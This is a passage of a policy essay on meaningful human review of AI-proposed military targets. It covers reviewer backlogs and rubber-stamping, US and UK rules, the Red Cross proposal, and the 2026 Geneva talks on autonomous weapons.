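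Hill and Gerras expect something similar in high-intensity war, where sensors and autonomous systems will require more decisions than people can make, and a queue will form. Suppose software proposes 12 targets an hour and a reviewer can assess ten. After eight hours, 16 targets are waiting, and the last will wait more than an hour and a half, by which time its evidence may be out of date.

They predict that the people in charge of the queue will improvise. These people may approve many recommendations as a single decision, or accept whatever the software proposes. They may also change its settings without permission, for instance by reducing the information on the screen or letting the software handle more cases by itself. The army would go on saying that a human was in control, and would not learn otherwise until something went badly wrong.

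This is a serious objection to every remedy above except planted targets. Reviewers who are behind will write the same reason for every target and find a way past a block on old records. Planted targets would still reveal that reviewers had stopped checking, as long as the reviewers could not recognise them.

But the article's evidence better fits an army that sets its own pace than one rushed by an enemy. It quotes an Israeli officer who said that after each target there were "another 36,000 waiting". The army could have left those names on the list. In the queue example, a second reviewer would raise capacity to 20 an hour and clear the backlog. An army fighting off a mass drone attack may be unable to wait or add reviewers. In that case, it may be more honest for the army to say that it is using an autonomous weapon and set limits accordingly than to claim that a person reviews each target.

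Hill and Gerras also mention research by Shane Schweitzer and others, in which people judged job applicants less capable of complex thoughts and emotions when told that an algorithm, rather than a human analyst, had selected them. If the same happens with names on a target list, decision support could make a reviewer care less about mistakes even without time pressure. Nobody seems to have tested this on strike approvals.

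### What the United States, Britain and the Red Cross ask for

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve every attack. Its 2023 version does not specify when people should exercise the judgment it asks for, so Santoro can fairly claim that limits set in advance would comply. The directive also requires weapons to be readily understandable to trained operators, give clear feedback on their status, and have clear procedures for switching their functions on and off. Reviewers would benefit from similar rules, but the directive does not cover software that only recommends targets. The update that the president ordered in June 2026 was due in early September.

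Britain asks for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Involvement is weaker than control, and confirming a score, as the analyst did in Christo's case, counts as involvement. In February 2026 the defence ministry began to review its rules on autonomous systems, according to TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano*. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported in June that officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. One official said that Britain's adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop".

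The armed forces minister, Al Carns, said that an army must be able to take the human out of the loop when necessary. David Omand, a former head of the intelligence agency GCHQ, partly supported him. In 2014 Omand chaired a commission that doubted whether autonomous weapons could distinguish civilians from fighters. Vesti.bg's *Роботи с морал?*, which draws on an interview in the Guardian, reports that he now thinks machines could apply moral rules that people have written, while a person supervises the system but does not authorise each attack.

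This argument about removing the human largely leaves out decision support, which is much of what Britain is buying. In January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies that will develop such software for its Asgard programme, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026). The programme is part of a plan to increase "lethality" tenfold over ten years. Unless the number of reviewers or the speed of their checks also increases tenfold, each target will get less attention. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) calls for mandatory testing and more openness about how the forces use AI. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, Britain could not tell whether its reviewers were catching mistakes.

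The Red Cross avoids having to define how much human control is enough by limiting what machines may attack. ICRC (2026) recommends a binding ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, and would restrict the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. These are the easiest targets for software to recognise and for people to check. The proposal covers only autonomous weapons, so an army could obey it and still let officers approve the names of suspected fighters in seconds. The same distinction would work well for decision support, with stricter checks for people than for tanks.

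### What states agreed in Geneva

Diplomats discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. After three years of work, its group of government experts adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment.

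*Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft from December, is about weapons, not how people should review the targets that software proposes. It describes the weapons as able to identify, select and engage a target without intervention. A system that needs a person to approve each target seems to fall outside that description, even if the person approves every one.

States also weakened the text before adopting it. An earlier draft, which Wood quotes, required the effects of these weapons to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using them. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version dropped all four requirements after Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on changes. The loss of explainability may matter least, since explanations of single outputs often don't help users much. Predictability and reliability matter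 more, because without them nobody can know how often a system is right in given conditions.

Governments also disagree about what the remaining words mean. Turkey stated, according to a UN transcript, that the references to control and judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control over a weapon.

The treaty's members met again in November to decide what to do with the report. On 21 November they gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The mandate says "develop" because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that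 about 100 countries had wanted binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, and decisions need consensus. Britain, which had earlier considered existing law sufficient, joined the consensus.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Even a binding treaty might not help the reviewer if it covered only weapons that attack without approval, because an army could avoid it by adding a person who approves every target, however quickly. Amoroso and colleagues would like a treaty that also covers decision support, but they doubt that states will agree on one soon. Their second choice is for each state to write the requirement into its own military manuals, which needs no consensus in Geneva.
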